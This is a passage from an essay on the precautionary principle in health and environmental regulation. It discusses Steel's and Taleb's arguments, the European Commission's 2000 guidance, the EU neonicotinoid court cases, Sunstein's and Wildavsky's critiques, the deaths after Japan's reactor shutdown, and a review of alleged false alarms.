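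Writers also disagree about why worst cases deserve special attention. Gardiner's first condition suggests that the reason is that their probabilities are unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that avoiding risk is a better justification than avoiding unknown probabilities. If so, extra caution could be reasonable even when people know the probabilities.

### Uncertainty as no reason for inaction

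Steel argues from history that regulators have repeatedly delayed action against real hazards. If they keep making one type of serious error, he says, they should look for a way to correct it. He also examined alleged cases of excessive precaution. Often there had been no regulation, and most of the restrictions that did exist were narrow, cheap and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. He argues that regulators err towards delay because it tends to bring quick gains to influential people, while the harm is uncertain or falls on people far away or in the future.

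The historical record is lopsided because false alarms leave little evidence. Influence can also favor restriction, as when an established industry wants regulators to keep out a new competitor. Still, Steel's explanation fits asbestos and CFCs well.

His main rule is that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. The rule excludes ways of choosing that could postpone a decision forever. A regulator setting a limit for arsenic in drinking water, for example, could not wait for a precise count of the deaths at each level, but the rule does not determine whether the limit should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. Critics call this sort of rule trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty, but an official can agree with it in general and still delay a decision by asking for one more study every year.

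Steel adds two requirements to keep precautions in proportion to the threat. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring less costly precautions among those that meet the first requirement.

Suppose a government is considering a ban on a new vaccine that might damage the nerves. A rule against any action that might cause serious harm would both support the ban and rule it out, because the ban might allow an epidemic. Steel would raise the standard of evidence until the rule no longer contradicted itself. A rule that required scientific evidence of harm could consistently support the ban if there were such evidence of nerve damage but none that an epidemic was likely. If there were evidence of both dangers, the government would need a different measure, perhaps giving the vaccine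 only to those most at risk from the epidemic.

This is Steel's answer to the objection that precaution leads to paralysis. The answer works only if someone has looked for evidence of harm from the restriction as well as the technology.

### Repeated chances of ruin

A different argument concerns harms so severe that nobody could recover from them. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call this "ruin". A gambler who loses everything cannot return to the table, and an extinct species cannot recover. They would confine the principle to actions suspected of causing severe, system-wide harm, and would forbid those unless there is near-certainty that they are safe. Their reasons are these:

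1. Small chances of ruin add up if people keep taking them.
2. Global ruin lasts forever, so its cost is effectively infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh it.
3. In complex systems, experiments cannot reveal every possible consequence, so they cannot give enough assurance of safety.

If each trial carries a 1 percent chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 independent trials is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent. Taleb and colleagues use one in ten thousand as their example of a small risk, which takes many more trials to add up.

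| Chance of ruin per trial | Survive 10 trials | Survive 100 trials | Survive 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This is a good argument against a habit of accepting such risks one at a time because each looks small. But the calculation assumes that every trial carries a fresh chance of ruin, which may not be true when the risk comes from ignorance about a technology. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a new chemical has a fatal property, which would cause ruin the first time anyone used it. If the world survives the first use, the chemical does not have the property and the next 99 uses add no danger, so overall the chance of surviving all 100 uses is 99 percent. The total risk can also stay small if people learn to make each trial safer. If the chance of ruin starts at 1 percent and halves with each trial, the chance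 of surviving any number of trials is about 98 percent.

The claim that ruin is infinitely bad causes more trouble. If any chance of ruin outweighs every finite benefit, then a tiny chance that the restriction itself leads to ruin is an equally decisive reason against restricting. Manson raised this difficulty against versions of the precautionary principle that treat the mere possibility of catastrophe as enough to justify restriction. He compared them to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment, which faces the similar objection that some other god might punish belief.

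Taleb and colleagues can partly avoid this problem because they treat some classes of risk as having practically no probability. They point out that the earth has survived natural variations for three billion years. But their reply depends on which risks count as genuine, and people must settle that with evidence. Someone who thinks ruin is extremely bad, but not infinitely bad, can accept the first step and still compare probabilities.

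Their limit on the principle also excludes most technologies. They would judge small amounts of nuclear power by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the harm from an accident is large but local. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread. However, neither a gene's ability to spread nor the survival calculation shows that the gene could ruin the world's ecosystems or food supply.

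### Bans, moratoria, approval duties and exposure limits

Stirling describes precaution as taking the time and effort to gather more relevant information and consider more options. Restrictions called precautionary are not always bans, and they differ in what they allow and in who must act before the rules change.

| Restriction | What it allows | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No use of the kind it covers | A new decision to repeal it |
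| Moratorium | No use for a set period or until a stated condition is met | The end of the period or fulfilment of the condition |
| Pre-market approval duty | Use of each product that passes review | Evidence from the applicant |
| Exposure limit | Use below a set dose or concentration | A decision to revise the limit |

The differences between these restrictions matter for gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a whole wild population. Munthe (2017), in *Precaution and Ethics*, mentions proposals to use them in mosquitoes against the Zika virus. A ban would prevent any release, and a moratorium would prevent releases temporarily. Under an approval duty, a developer could release one type of mosquito once a regulator had approved that type. An exposure limit would be of little use because the change is meant to spread after release. Munthe also asks how responsible it is to continue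 with established methods when less dangerous alternatives may exist. For mosquitoes, those methods could include insecticides.

Exposure limits suit substances whose harm depends on the dose. Toxicologists often take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100, because people may be more sensitive than the animals. If animals tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people becomes 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for someone weighing 70 kilograms. The factor of 100 is a cautious default until better information is available, not an estimate of how much more sensitive people are.

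### What "until more is known" requires

A restriction does not produce knowledge by itself. If a government bans a pesticide and nobody studies it, officials will know as little after ten years as they did at the start.

The burden of proof affects who investigates a technology's risks. When a product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to investigate. A maker who needs approval has a reason to pay for tests, but also to hope for a particular result, so the regulator should specify the tests and see all the data. A moratorium on a whole class of products weakens the incentive to pay for tests, because each firm can wait for a competitor to fund research that would benefit them all. Public money may then be necessary. One proposal is to share the burden of proof, with opponents supplying some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and proponents supplying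 information about the activity.

In the economist Alan Randall's version of the precautionary principle, a precaution should both protect people from a threat and generate evidence about it. The more evidence a precaution is likely to generate, the less evidence regulators need before imposing it. Regulators therefore have a reason to exempt well-contained research from a ban, and to prefer a restriction that includes funded studies to one that only keeps the product off the market.

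Whoever restricts a technology must decide in advance what evidence would be enough to lift the restriction. The standard should name particular questions rather than require full understanding, because, as the European Environment Agency warns, some ignorance remains however sophisticated knowledge becomes. For a pesticide suspected of killing bees, a government might promise to lift a moratorium if field studies over three seasons, with enough hives to detect a 10 percent loss, found no such loss. It would also need to say who will run the studies, and what will happen if they find harm or if nobody completes them.

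The European Commission's guidance of 2000 expects precautionary measures to be temporary. A restriction that its supporters describe as temporary is still permanent in practice unless there is a way to learn more about the technology and a standard for lifting the restriction. Taleb and colleagues come close to supporting a permanent restriction, because they demand near-certainty of safety but deny that experiments can provide it. However, they believe that scientists can determine whether a harm could spread through a whole system without knowing exactly what the harm would be. A developer might therefore escape their restriction by showing that a modified plant cannot breed outside the field.

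The length of the restriction should depend on how long the evidence takes to collect. Three seasons may be enough to count bees, but they would reveal little about a cancer that takes thirty years to develop, unless researchers could find an earlier sign of it in animals or cells.

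## The European Commission's 2000 guidance on provisional precaution

*Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the European Union's main guidance on restricting a product that nobody has proved harmful. The European Commission proposes EU laws and makes many regulatory decisions itself, so the guidance is partly for its own staff. It has no legal force of its own, but courts have used it to judge particular restrictions.

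### Food scares and trade disputes

The EU's treaty required environmental policy to follow the precautionary principle but did not define it. Disputes about food made a definition more urgent. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on British beef exports during the BSE crisis, ruling that authorities could act before the danger was fully apparent. A year later the EU's national governments asked the Commission for clear guidelines.

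Other countries suspected that Europeans were using precaution to keep out foreign goods. In 1985 the EU had banned growth hormones in cattle farming, which also shut out American and Canadian beef. *What Price Safety?* (Majone, 2002) recounts that the EU's own scientific experts had found no significant harm from hormones used according to good veterinary practice. The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which ruled that the EU had not based its ban on a risk assessment. The Commission therefore wanted to show that precaution could comply with trade law, and to stop EU countries from using it as an excuse to block each other's products.

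### From a suspected harm to a measure

Officials who follow the guidance first identify a harm the product might cause. Scientists then examine how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the product people or wildlife encounter, and how likely and severe the harm would be. They complete as much of this as they can and report what remains uncertain. Officials should also consider a minority scientific opinion if the scientists who hold it are credible.

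The precautionary principle applies only if this evaluation leaves the size of the risk unsettled. The Commission distinguishes the principle from the caution that scientists build into their calculations, as when they divide a safe animal dose by 100. Like Gardiner's rule, the guidance is meant for uncertainty rather than ignorance, because officials must first identify a possible harm.

The Commission calls the decision whether to act political, because it depends on how much risk a society will accept. Officials may decide to do nothing. They may also fund research or inform the public, both of which the Commission counts as possible precautionary measures.

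Suppose two small studies suggest that a scent used in candles damages the lungs of mice. A government could apply the precautionary principle by paying for a larger study and advising people with asthma to avoid the candles, without restricting sales. It would also be doing some of what van de Poel asks of a responsible experiment, so the two responses to ignorance can overlap in practice.

If officials decide on a stronger measure, it must satisfy the principles that the Commission applies to the management of any risk:

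| Principle | What the measure must do |
|---|---|
| Proportionality | Match the chosen level of protection without aiming at zero risk; a ban may be excessive if a milder measure protects people equally well |
| Non-discrimination | Treat comparable situations alike, wherever the product comes from |
| Consistency | Resemble existing measures in similar areas where the data are complete |
| Costs and benefits | Bring an overall advantage compared with doing nothing, in the short and long term |
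| Review | Change or end if new scientific findings justify it |

When officials compare costs and benefits, they should include an economic analysis where possible, but they may also consider whether the public would accept each option. They should give public health more weight than economic considerations.

The Commission decides case by case who bears the burden of proof. Makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives already need approval before selling a product, so they must show that it is safe. For most other products, consumers or public authorities must show that the product is dangerous. The Commission may shift the burden to the maker of a particular product, such as the candle scent, but it refuses to make this a general rule. In this respect its guidance is weaker than the Wingspread Statement.

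### How long a provisional measure lasts

The Commission describes precautionary measures as provisional, meaning that they remain in force as long as the data are "incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive" and the risk is still too high to impose on society. They do not expire on a set date.

If a government provisionally restricted the candle scent and research later showed that the scent was harmless, the government would lift the restriction. If research showed that the scent was dangerous, the government could replace the provisional restriction with an ordinary one. If the results remained unclear, the provisional restriction would continue unless officials decided that the risk was tolerable.

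If a restriction simply expired on a set date, protection might end before researchers had finished their work, and a maker who expected the restriction to lapse would have little reason to hurry them. The Commission instead requires research to continue while the restriction lasts, and does not accept tight budgets or political priorities as excuses for excessive delay.

International trade law makes some of these duties binding. The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, known as the SPS Agreement, covers rules that protect human, animal and plant health from such things as food contaminants and disease. Governments normally need sufficient scientific evidence for these rules. Article 5.7 allows a provisional exception, for which the WTO's Appellate Body has identified four requirements:

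1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the pertinent information available.
3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A government must meet all four requirements. If it bans an imported fruit for fear of a plant disease and then makes no effort to learn more, it breaches the agreement, even if the science is still uncertain. The length of a reasonable period depends partly on how hard the missing information is to obtain. But only another government can bring a complaint to the WTO, so a restriction that no trading partner objects to may escape scrutiny.

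Article 7 of the EU's General Food Law, adopted in 2002, contains a similar rule. If an assessment identifies a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists, authorities may take provisional measures while they await the information for a fuller assessment. They must review those measures within a reasonable period, which depends on the nature of the risk. Like Article 5.7, the rule sets no fixed deadline.

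### Fifteen laws and decisions compared

*Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examines whether EU institutions follow the guidance. Garnett and Parsons searched the EU's legal database for the term "precautionary principle" and found it in 113 pieces of legislation and 109 court judgments. From these they chose eight laws, three regulatory decisions and four court rulings to study closely. They graded each application from weak to strong, according to the severity of the feared harm, the evidence required and the action taken, including any provision for review.

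Three of the laws applied precaution strongly, three moderately and two weakly. A directive on genetically modified organisms, for example, requires developers to complete satisfactory field tests before selling a product. A directive on offshore drilling allows operators to stop reducing the risk of an accident once the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Five of the seven decisions and rulings applied precaution weakly, requiring firm evidence of harm. In one of these, the Court of Justice ruled against Dutch restrictions on foods with added vitamins because the government had too little evidence of a real threat to health. Garnett and Parsons concluded that courts followed the guidance more consistently than lawmakers did.

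The sample gives only limited support to this conclusion. Garnett and Parsons chose cases to illustrate different uses of the principle, so their figures do not show how common each use is. Two of the cases, including the ruling on British beef, predate the guidance. The beef ruling required the least evidence and was the only one of the four that concerned a ban imposed by the Commission. The courts may have looked consistent partly because most of the rulings concerned national rules that could obstruct trade within the EU.

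The pesticide company Syngenta commissioned the review. Cranfield University, where Garnett and Parsons worked, says Syngenta insisted that they have complete academic freedom. But Syngenta was then suing the Commission over precautionary restrictions on one of its insecticides, and stood to gain from evidence that the Commission applied the principle inconsistently. Garnett and Parsons published their grades case by case, so readers can check them.

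### The neonicotinoid restrictions

The insecticide in Syngenta's lawsuit was a neonicotinoid. Farmers often put neonicotinoids on seeds before sowing, and traces can later reach the crop's nectar and pollen, where bees encounter them. *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union judgment that ended the litigation, contains a detailed history of the restrictions.

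The EU had already approved three neonicotinoids: imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam. After misuse of pesticides containing them led to losses of honeybee colonies, the Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2011 to examine the standard method of assessing risks to bees, and EFSA found several weaknesses. In March 2012, two studies in the journal *Science* concluded that ordinary levels of two neonicotinoids could considerably affect the survival of honeybee and bumblebee colonies. EFSA thought further research was needed at other levels of exposure.

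In January 2013 EFSA reported high short-term risks to bees from several uses of the chemicals. The sources included dust released during sowing and residues in nectar and pollen. It also listed many gaps in the data, including on the long-term survival of honeybee colonies and the risk to other pollinators.

The Commission acted before scientists had filled these gaps. In May 2013 it banned all use by amateur gardeners and most uses on about 100 crops, including maize, sunflowers and oilseed rape. It still allowed professional use in greenhouses and spraying after a crop had flowered. A study for the European Parliament had recommended a total ban, so this was the milder option under discussion.

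Bayer and Syngenta asked the EU's General Court to annul the restrictions. Syngenta also sought at least 367.9 million euros in compensation, according to EUbusiness. The General Court dismissed both cases in May 2018. Bayer appealed to the Court of Justice, which ruled against it in 2021.

The courts held that the Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the chemicals still met the conditions for approval. Once the Commission had supplied this, the makers had to show that the chemicals still met those conditions. Bayer's monitoring data cast some doubt on the new studies but could not show that the concern was unfounded. Nobody knew how many bees a colony could lose before it was in danger, and under this rule that uncertainty counted against the makers.

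Bayer argued that it should have had time to produce the missing data. The General Court accepted that a later assessment would have drawn on better science, and that acting sooner might mean restricting uses that were safe. But waiting would have left bees exposed for longer if the danger was real. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that the Commission did not have to wait for new studies.

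The Commission may review a chemical's approval at any time, but to restrict the chemical after the review, it needs scientific or technical grounds for concluding that the chemical no longer meets the conditions for approval. A Bayer spokesperson, quoted in Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021), complained that the Commission now had "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence. The complaint is roughly right about starting a review.

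A related case tested the duty to compare costs and benefits. The General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018) reports that on the same day the court annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting or failing to act. For the neonicotinoids, the Commission had included the main results of an industry study in an annex to an internal note. Bayer dismissed this as four bullet points, but the court found it sufficient, along with the other information the Commission had considered. Officials therefore cannot ignore the costs of a restriction, but they may examine them quite briefly. According to Agri-Pulse, the fipronil ruling had little practical effect on farmers because BASF had already decided not to renew the product's registration as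 a seed treatment.

Less than two weeks after these rulings, the Commission tightened the provisional restrictions that the EU had placed on neonicotinoids five years earlier. Farmers could now use the three chemicals only in permanent greenhouses, on plants that stayed there for their whole lives. Bayer did not challenge the stricter rules.

### Majone's criticism

Majone objects that the Commission has made "provisional" almost meaningless. Science about low-level risks is rarely conclusive. Toxicologists often have to estimate the effects of small doses on people from the effects of large doses on animals, and the same results may fit both a model with a safe dose and a model without one. If officials can keep a restriction until the data are conclusive, they may be able to keep it forever. They also decide for themselves whether the risk is too high, and Majone doubts that a WTO panel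 could apply such a subjective standard.

The guidance never forces a reluctant government to lift a restriction while the science is unsettled, but it does require the government to continue research and review the measure. Critics can check whether it has done so. A WTO panel, for example, can find out whether a government has commissioned any studies, even though it may struggle to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

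Majone also complains that the Commission considers only costs within the EU. His example is aflatoxin, a cancer-causing contaminant of nuts and cereals, for which the Commission proposed a strict limit in the late 1990s. The limit would have prevented less than one death a year in the EU compared with the international guideline. World Bank economists estimated that the limit would cost nine African countries about $700 million a year in lost exports.

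These figures are a strong argument against the limit, although the lost income would be smaller than the lost export revenue because farmers would save some of the cost of growing and shipping the crops. The figures are less relevant to provisional measures. Experts could estimate how many deaths the limit would prevent, so this was closer to a case of risk than of uncertainty, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis could have dealt with it.

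### Whether provisional measures are revisited

The hormone ban fits Majone's suspicions better than the neonicotinoid restrictions do. After the EU's experts reported no significant harm, the Commission considered relaxing its policy. The European Parliament objected, and the Commission cancelled further meetings of the experts. Defenders of the ban then appealed to consumers' general interests instead of a danger to health. The ban predates the guidance, but it shows that new evidence may not change a policy if officials prefer not to use it.

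There seems to be no published count of how often the EU revisits or relaxes its provisional measures. Garnett and Parsons found that some laws in their sample required a review, but none of their cases made clear what would justify reassessing the risk or who had to produce the evidence.

Pesticide law made it easier to revisit decisions. The first approval of a chemical could last no more than ten years, the Commission could reopen it sooner, and EFSA could assess new studies. An expiry date or a scheduled review can give regulators a similar occasion to reconsider other products.

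## The charge that precaution paralyses and stops learning

Critics make two separate objections to precaution, that it paralyses regulators and that it stops people from learning. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), argues that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option, including restriction, and so gives no guidance. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argues that precaution gives bad guidance, because people learn how to be safe by making mistakes. A regulator could meet Sunstein's objection by adopting a consistent rule and still prevent this kind of learning.

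### Sunstein's argument that the principle forbids everything

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that may cause serious harm, even if nobody can show that the harm is likely.
2. Every option, including restriction and doing nothing, may cause serious harm.
3. The principle therefore forbids every option.

American regulators faced a choice of this kind in the late 1970s over nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham. Scientists had found that nitrites react in the body with other substances in food to form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning, and Hansen and Tickner report that nobody had found another preservative with all the same properties. A rule against anything that may cause serious harm would have ruled out both allowing nitrites and banning them.

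Sunstein argues that many people think the strong principle gives guidance, when it gives none, because they notice some risks and overlook others. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they pay more attention to the harm a new technology might add than to the harm it might remove. They tend to assume that nature is benign. They also worry about vivid dangers without asking how likely they are, and they overlook the side effects of regulation. On this account, someone who thinks mainly about cancer will believe that the principle requires a ban on nitrites, and someone who thinks mainly about botulism will believe the opposite.

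Sunstein accepts reasonable precautions, which he compares to smoke alarms and insurance. He also accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation.

### Replies to Sunstein

If "may" covers any possibility of harm, the second premise is hard to deny, because somebody can always imagine a way for a ban to end in disaster. But a principle can require scientific evidence or a plausible mechanism, and then the second premise has to be checked case by case. It is sometimes false. For example, replacing CFC spray cans with pump sprays did not plausibly threaten anyone with serious harm.

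A threshold of plausibility also screens out real dangers that nobody can yet explain, as with CFCs. It would not have settled the dispute over nitrites, where there was good evidence of danger on both sides.

Under Steel's consistency requirement, a rule that counted against both options could not justify either, so regulators would have needed a different measure. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture adopted one, requiring meat companies to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders nitrosamine formation. The department then began to monitor bacon, and within a year nearly all of it was free from confirmable levels of nitrosamines. According to Hansen and Tickner, the industry eventually cut the nitrite left in cured meat to a fifth of its former level without weakening the protection against botulism.

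Sunstein says the strong principle also forbids intermediate measures, and he is right if any remaining risk is enough to rule out a measure. A regulator who asks for evidence of serious harm can accept a small remaining risk. But Steel's requirement does not guarantee that a good intermediate measure exists.

Comparing worst cases avoids paralysis. Gardiner's rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which always leaves at least one option, however dangerous they all are. Suppose that banning a preservative could at worst cause 50 deaths a year and allowing it could at worst cause 500. The rule selects the ban, even though people might die either way.

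Sunstein could reply that a regulator who compares harms on both sides has abandoned the precautionary principle for the broad view of risk that he recommends. This is partly true, but a disagreement about probabilities remains. A cost-benefit analyst might guess that the 50 deaths are certain and that the 500 have a 1 percent chance. That makes five expected deaths against 50, so the analyst would allow the preservative. Someone following Gardiner's rule would refuse to rely on such a guess and ban it.

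Defenders of precaution could also say that their principle applies only to new activities, not restrictions. The Wingspread Statement can be read this way, since it refers to an "activity" that raises threats. This removes the contradiction but is a poor reply, because if the principle is meant to protect people's health, there is no good reason to ignore the people whose health a restriction damages.

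The argument does not apply to weaker formulations of the precautionary principle. Rio Principle 15, for example, leaves governments free to consider the harm a restriction might do. Sunstein's earlier Cato Institute article, *Paralyzing Principle*, makes the charge against the strong version, which reverses the burden of proof and is not confined to serious or irreversible damage.

| Version of the principle | Effect of Sunstein's objection |
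|---|---|
| Forbid whatever might conceivably cause harm | Defeated, because every option might |
| Require proof of harmlessness | Defeated if restrictions must meet the same standard; one-sided if they need not |
| Wingspread Statement | Gives no answer when there is evidence of harm on both sides |
| Taleb and colleagues' rule against ruin | Defeated only where the restriction might itself cause ruin |
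| Steel's and Gardiner's versions | Survive, because both can take account of harm from restriction |
| European Commission's 2000 guidance | Survives, because officials must compare acting with doing nothing |
| Rio Principle 15 | Survives, but leaves most of the decision to the government |

The objection therefore defeats a crude precautionary rule that some campaigners have come close to endorsing, but it is much weaker against the versions that philosophers defend and governments apply.

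### Wildavsky's argument that safety has to be discovered

On 1 April 1979, a few days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky wrote a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*. He had recently published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", and in the letter, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, denied that the accident had refuted it. His book developed the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

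1. Nobody can know beforehand everything that makes a new technology dangerous.
2. People find out mostly by using it and correcting what goes wrong.
3. Those who demand "trial without error" would allow no use until somebody has solved the technology's problems.
4. Their demand therefore prevents people from discovering the dangers and learning how to reduce them.

The economist David Pearce had made such a demand. Wildavsky thought it would leave people less safe, because they learn from small errors how to avoid or survive large ones. He called the attempt to predict and prevent dangers "anticipation", and preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, explained that when very many people in a decentralised society make small ventures into the unknown, some "come to grief"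 but everyone else learns about the hazard before committing to a response.

Wildavsky also worried about what would replace a restricted product. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, summarises his example of chemicals and drugs with very low toxicity and long records of use. If regulators ban them, people may turn to little-known substitutes, and a measure meant to improve safety slightly could make it much worse.

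This objection is stronger than Sunstein's in one respect, because it applies even when a restriction would do no immediate harm. But Wildavsky did not defend every possible trial, and he agreed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. Rothenberg (1993), in *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, describes him as crediting competitive markets with the strengths of trial and error. Wildavsky's argument does not show that markets should run the trials, however, since a regulator can also organise them, for example by approving a drug for a few hundred patients before allowing wider use. The objection is strongest against requirements to prove harmlessness and against Taleb and colleagues' demand for near-certainty.

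### Learning without general use

The second step of Wildavsky's argument leaves out other ways of learning. Scientists can study a technology in laboratories, compare it with something familiar, and continue their research while a restriction is in force.

They did all of this with food irradiation, in which producers use radiation to kill pests and bacteria. In 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated canned bacon. They gave no new approvals for more than a decade, but research continued. The World Health Organization reviewed the evidence in 1981 and concluded that food irradiated up to a stated dose was safe. The US Food and Drug Administration examined more than 400 toxicological studies and allowed irradiated spices in 1983.

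Comparison with ordinary food helped too. Irradiation produces chemicals in food, and critics feared that some might cause cancer. But official reviews found that virtually all these chemicals also occur naturally in food or form when people heat it. Scientists could therefore draw on long experience with cooking.

Still, the learning was slow and less thorough than the number of studies suggests. Hansen and Tickner report that the Food and Drug Administration considered only five of the 400 studies properly done and strong enough to support safety on their own. Researchers also tried to build in a safety margin by feeding animals food irradiated at very high doses, but the animals refused to eat it.

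Comparisons can also mislead. In 1976 a new flu virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and earlier new strains had always led to major epidemics. American officials reasonably expected another, but none occurred.

Research during a restriction is least useful when the harm appears only after long or widespread use. Mobile phones are an example. When Hansen and Tickner wrote in 2013, most reviews had concluded that phones were probably not a health hazard to people who had used them for less than ten years. Experiments on cells had found measurable responses to radio waves, but nobody knew whether those responses were harmful. Researchers could study the effects of ten years of ordinary use only after many people had used phones for that long, so a ban that waited for this evidence would never have ended.

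The reply also fails if the restriction covers the research itself, or if nobody funds that research. It is less convincing when people need to learn how to operate a technology safely, since some of that skill comes from running it and dealing with faults. In these cases Wildavsky is right that a restriction can preserve the ignorance that justified it. That is a reason to permit limited use where mistakes would be small and easy to correct, but a weak one for permitting use where a single mistake could be ruinous, or where people would not notice the mistake for decades, as with asbestos.

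### Deaths after Japan shut its reactors

There is evidence that a restriction can cause deaths. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating, and electricity companies replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that electricity then became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather.

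The shutdown made the effect of electricity prices easier to isolate. Prices usually change for many reasons, some of which may also affect health, but here they rose because the reactors had closed. They also rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, so Neidell and colleagues could compare regions as well as periods. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which had 28 percent of Japan's population. If the effect was the same elsewhere, the national total would be about 4,600.

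They concluded that higher electricity prices had killed more people than the accident itself. The comparison depends partly on whether the accident's toll includes the more than a thousand deaths that officials attributed to the evacuation. It is also the wrong comparison for judging the shutdown, because closing reactors could only prevent future accidents.

Large radioactive releases have occurred at a rate of one per 4,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, running 50 Japanese reactors for four more years, or 200 reactor-years, would have carried about a 5 percent chance of a release. To prevent 4,600 deaths on average, the shutdown would have had to avert an accident that killed about 92,000 people (4,600 divided by 0.05). This rough calculation suggests that the shutdown caused more deaths than it prevented, unless the remaining reactors were far more dangerous than the worldwide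 average, which officials had some reason to fear after such an earthquake.

The calculation leaves out some harms from both the shutdown and nuclear accidents. The shutdown may also have killed people through air pollution from fossil fuels, which a study of electricity prices would miss. A nuclear accident also drives people from their homes and contaminates land. The government could have kept the reactors closed and helped poorer households pay for heating, which would have prevented some of the deaths. The published version, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), no longer has the precautionary principle in its title. That seems wise, since one shutdown of an established technology is weak evidence about precaution in general.

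### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner first published the review of 88 alleged false alarms in 2007 as a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner presented it again in 2013 for the European Environment Agency. The agency had earlier invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution but had received no suitable ones.

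The reviewers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of their cases came from a few critics of regulation, including Wildavsky. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", defined as 67 to 95 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national agencies, and finally on journal articles.

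| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Nitrites |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false alarms involved restrictions on a product or technology. One was the American warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats through a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans. The other was the delay in approving irradiated food. In a third case, the government encouraged farmers to plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as the year before.

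The fourth was the response to the flu virus at Fort Dix. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. By mid-December 1976 the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the authorities suspended the programme. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The precaution in this case was to introduce a product quickly, so the case supports Sunstein's point that a precaution can bring dangers of its own, but it offers little evidence about restricting new technologies.

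Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count shows that critics often chose poor examples, some of which, such as the destruction of the ozone layer, were plainly real dangers. But the count does not show that false alarms are rare among precautionary restrictions, because the reviewers started with a list of complaints rather than a list of restrictions.

The classification also tends to keep the count low. The reviewers called a risk real if there was a hazard and people or wildlife were exposed to it, even if the danger was small. Aflatoxin is on the list because Majone had complained that the European limit was too strict for the few deaths it would prevent. Classifying it as a real risk does not answer his complaint. Cox raised a similar problem, objecting that the reviewers had labelled highly uncertain risks as real.

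The 32 undecided cases matter even more. If a quarter of them involved regulation and eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to twelve. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and published the full list so people could check it.

The Japanese study and this review measure different things, so their findings need not conflict. Neidell and colleagues estimated the harm done by one restriction, while Hansen and colleagues tried to find out how often restrictions are mistaken. Five mistaken restrictions that each cause 1,000 deaths do ten times as much harm as fifty that each cause ten. A restriction can also do more harm than good without being a false alarm in the reviewers' sense. Japan's reactors posed a real danger, so the reviewers would not have added the shutdown to their four false alarms, however many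 people died of cold.

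## The charge that experimentation makes harm seem normal

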